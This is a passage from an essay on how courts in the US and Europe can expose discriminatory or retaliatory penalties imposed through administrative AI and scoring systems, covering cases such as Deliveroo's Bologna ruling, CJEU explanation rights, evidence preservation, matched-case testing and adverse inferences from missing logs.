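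DHS once lifted a much larger penalty in the same Global Entry program after a comparison between states undermined its reason for imposing it. In February 2020 it stopped New York residents from joining or renewing, saying the state had cut off its access to driver records. NYCLU's *Lewis-McCoy et al. v Department of Homeland Security* describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs called the decision retaliatory and estimated that about 175,000 people would lose membership by the end of the year. In July government lawyers admitted to the court that other states and territories also restricted the data, and that DHS had not excluded their residents. DHS then lifted the ban. The comparison was easy because there are only about 50 states and their policies are public.

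### The American retreat from disparate impact

Some American civil rights laws don't require proof of intent. Under the theory of disparate impact, which the Supreme Court accepted in an employment case in 1971, a practice that burdens one race or sex much more than others is unlawful unless there is a good enough reason for it. A plaintiff can therefore start a case with a disparity that an auditor has found.

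In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified disparate impact in programs it funds. In January 2026 the housing department proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules. The administration argues that liability for unequal results pushes organizations to balance their numbers by making decisions based on race. People can still sue under the employment and housing statutes. But since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, only the government has been able to enforce the disparate-impact rules for federally funded programs.

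The change makes little direct difference to people on a private list or members of a party, because these laws never covered them. It matters more to an operator who dislikes a racial or religious group and can burden that group through a neutral-looking rule. It also removes a reason for agencies to collect the data auditors need.

### Moving the burden of proof in Europe

European courts are more willing to make the institution explain a disparity. In *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic* (2007), 18 Roma children from Ostrava complained that officials had placed them in schools for pupils with learning disabilities. Statistics they submitted showed that 50.3% of Roma pupils in the city attended such schools, against 1.8% of others. The European Court of Human Rights held that reliable statistics can shift the burden of proof to the government, even without proof of intent. The Czech government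 could not justify the difference, and the children won. They relied on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also covers discrimination based on political opinion. Members of a disfavored party could therefore use it if the penalty concerns another convention right, such as freedom of association.

The EU's own court had gone further in a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, where workers couldn't tell how their employer calculated pay supplements. The court held that if women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, an employer with such an opaque system had to prove that it did not discriminate. Applying the same approach to administrative AI would remove most of the advantage an operator gets from secrecy.

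EU law also gives individuals a right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used with her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a matched-case test on her own file. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

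However, this right covers only fully or almost fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. An extra document request or a few weeks' delay may not qualify. Member states can also restrict the right for purposes such as tax enforcement and public security. An operator who lies about the criteria will give a clear but false explanation, so someone has to be able to check it against the system.

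### The riders who went on strike

The closest European case to a small algorithmic penalty for a protected act involved a private company and a simple scoring system. Deliveroo's food delivery riders in Italy booked their shifts on an app. Those with the best scores could book from 11 a.m. on Mondays, while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when many of the good shifts had gone. Riders lost reliability points if they missed a booked shift without cancelling it at least 24 hours ahead, whatever the reason, so they could lose points for joining a strike.

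Three unions sued, and a court in Bologna ruled for them on December 31, 2020. It found that treating all absences alike discriminated indirectly against riders who exercised their right to strike. Deliveroo objected that the unions had not identified any rider who had lost shifts because of a strike. The court did not require them to, and it counted Deliveroo's failure to explain exactly how the ranking worked against the company. It also noted that Deliveroo could have made an exception for strikes, since the system already had exceptions for some absences, such as those after certain accidents. The court awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. The company had already stopped using the booking system.

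Under the American retaliation test, the riders might well have lost, because nothing in the ruling showed that Deliveroo meant to punish strikers. The unions didn't have to prove that intent. They also didn't need the source code, because they knew the rule about late cancellations and could work out how it would affect a striker. If Deliveroo had instead lowered the scores of individual union organizers by hand, nobody could have detected it from the published rules.

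### Orders that produce evidence

A court can often help a victim more by securing the evidence early than by deciding the case quickly, so the first request should usually be for an order to preserve it. For an administrative AI, the order has to cover the prompts, lists, thresholds, overrides and discarded outputs, and a working copy of the model, since the provider may retire the model within months. If a contractor runs the software, the order should cover the contractor too.

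Preserving evidence can harm people's privacy. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright suit by the New York Times and others. The company objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices, and the order to keep new conversations ended that September. In Maine, the government was keeping images of Hilton and Fagan partly because their lawsuit required it to, although they had sued partly to have such data removed. A judge can reduce the harm by having a neutral party hold the data and forbidding the agency to use them outside the case.

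Next, the plaintiff needs access to the material. Agencies may object that prompts reveal how they catch fraud, or that internal discussions are privileged. A protective order can restrict the material so that only lawyers and experts can see it. In the OpenAI case, the judge ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a court could plausibly do the same with a benefits system's logs. But secrecy makes it harder for the public to examine the evidence. In the humanities case, the public could read the ChatGPT prompt and look for its flaws, while in Maine even the government's reasons for sealing the evidence are largely secret.

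If the two sides don't trust each other's experts, a federal judge can appoint a neutral one. Judges rarely do this, but a dispute over software suits it well. The expert could proceed as follows:

1. Obtain the model, prompt, lists and settings from the date of the decision, and check them against any fingerprints that outside witnesses hold.
2. Run a set of real past cases to confirm that the system reproduces the decisions people received.
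3. Run the plaintiff's file many times as it was, and many times without her name or the suspected trait.
4. Report the two rates to both sides without revealing the code or other people's files.

Suppose the system requests a document in 60% of the runs with her details and 6% of the runs without them. Then there is about a 90% chance that the request she received was due to the targeting. This is far better evidence for her than the group's average. If the rates are the same, the software probably didn't single her out, though a clerk still could have.

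### When the records are missing

If the agency has lost the evidence, a judge or jury may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the agency. This inference is more reasonable if an honest office would rarely lose such records. The table uses invented figures: a 10% chance that the office targeted the plaintiff, before anyone learns that the records are missing, and a 40% chance that an office with something to hide would lose them.

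| What is missing | Chance that an honest office would lose it | Chance of targeting, given the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old files that the office had no duty to keep | 20% | 18% |
| A log that the law required it to keep | 5% | 47% |
| Only the plaintiff's entries, from a log with outside witnesses | 0.5% | 90% |

A missing record is strong evidence only where records almost never go missing. A tamper-evident log is therefore useful in court even after someone destroys part of it.

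American federal courts make it harder to penalize a party for losing electronic records. Under a rule revised in 2015, a judge can act only if the party should have saved the information for a lawsuit it was facing or expected, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and can't replace it from another source. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge can tell the jury it may assume the records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party *intended* to deprive its opponent of them, and even gross carelessness doesn't meet that test. The rule's drafters worried that companies were spending heavily to store enormous amounts of data for fear of losing a case over data they had lost by accident.

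The rule works poorly against deniable penalties. A victim who suspects nothing for a year can't warn the office to keep its logs, and an office that deletes everything after 90 days has an innocent explanation for the gap. To use the missing logs as evidence of a hidden motive for the penalty, the plaintiff must first prove that the office had a hidden motive for deleting them. The labor board deleted the DOGE accounts before auditors asked for them, but that would probably not support an adverse inference without evidence that the board expected a lawsuit and wanted to hide something.

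European discrimination law is somewhat more flexible. In 2012 the EU's court ruled that Galina Meister, a rejected job applicant, had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything as part of the evidence against it. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a stronger rule for high-risk AI, which would have let courts order companies and agencies to disclose evidence about their systems and presume a breach of duty if they refused. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

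A legislature could still adopt a narrower version in which an agency that can't produce a log it was legally required to keep has to prove that its decision was lawful. Some honest offices with broken servers would lose cases they should have won, but that mistake does the public little harm when the remedy is to process a permit or withdraw a document request.
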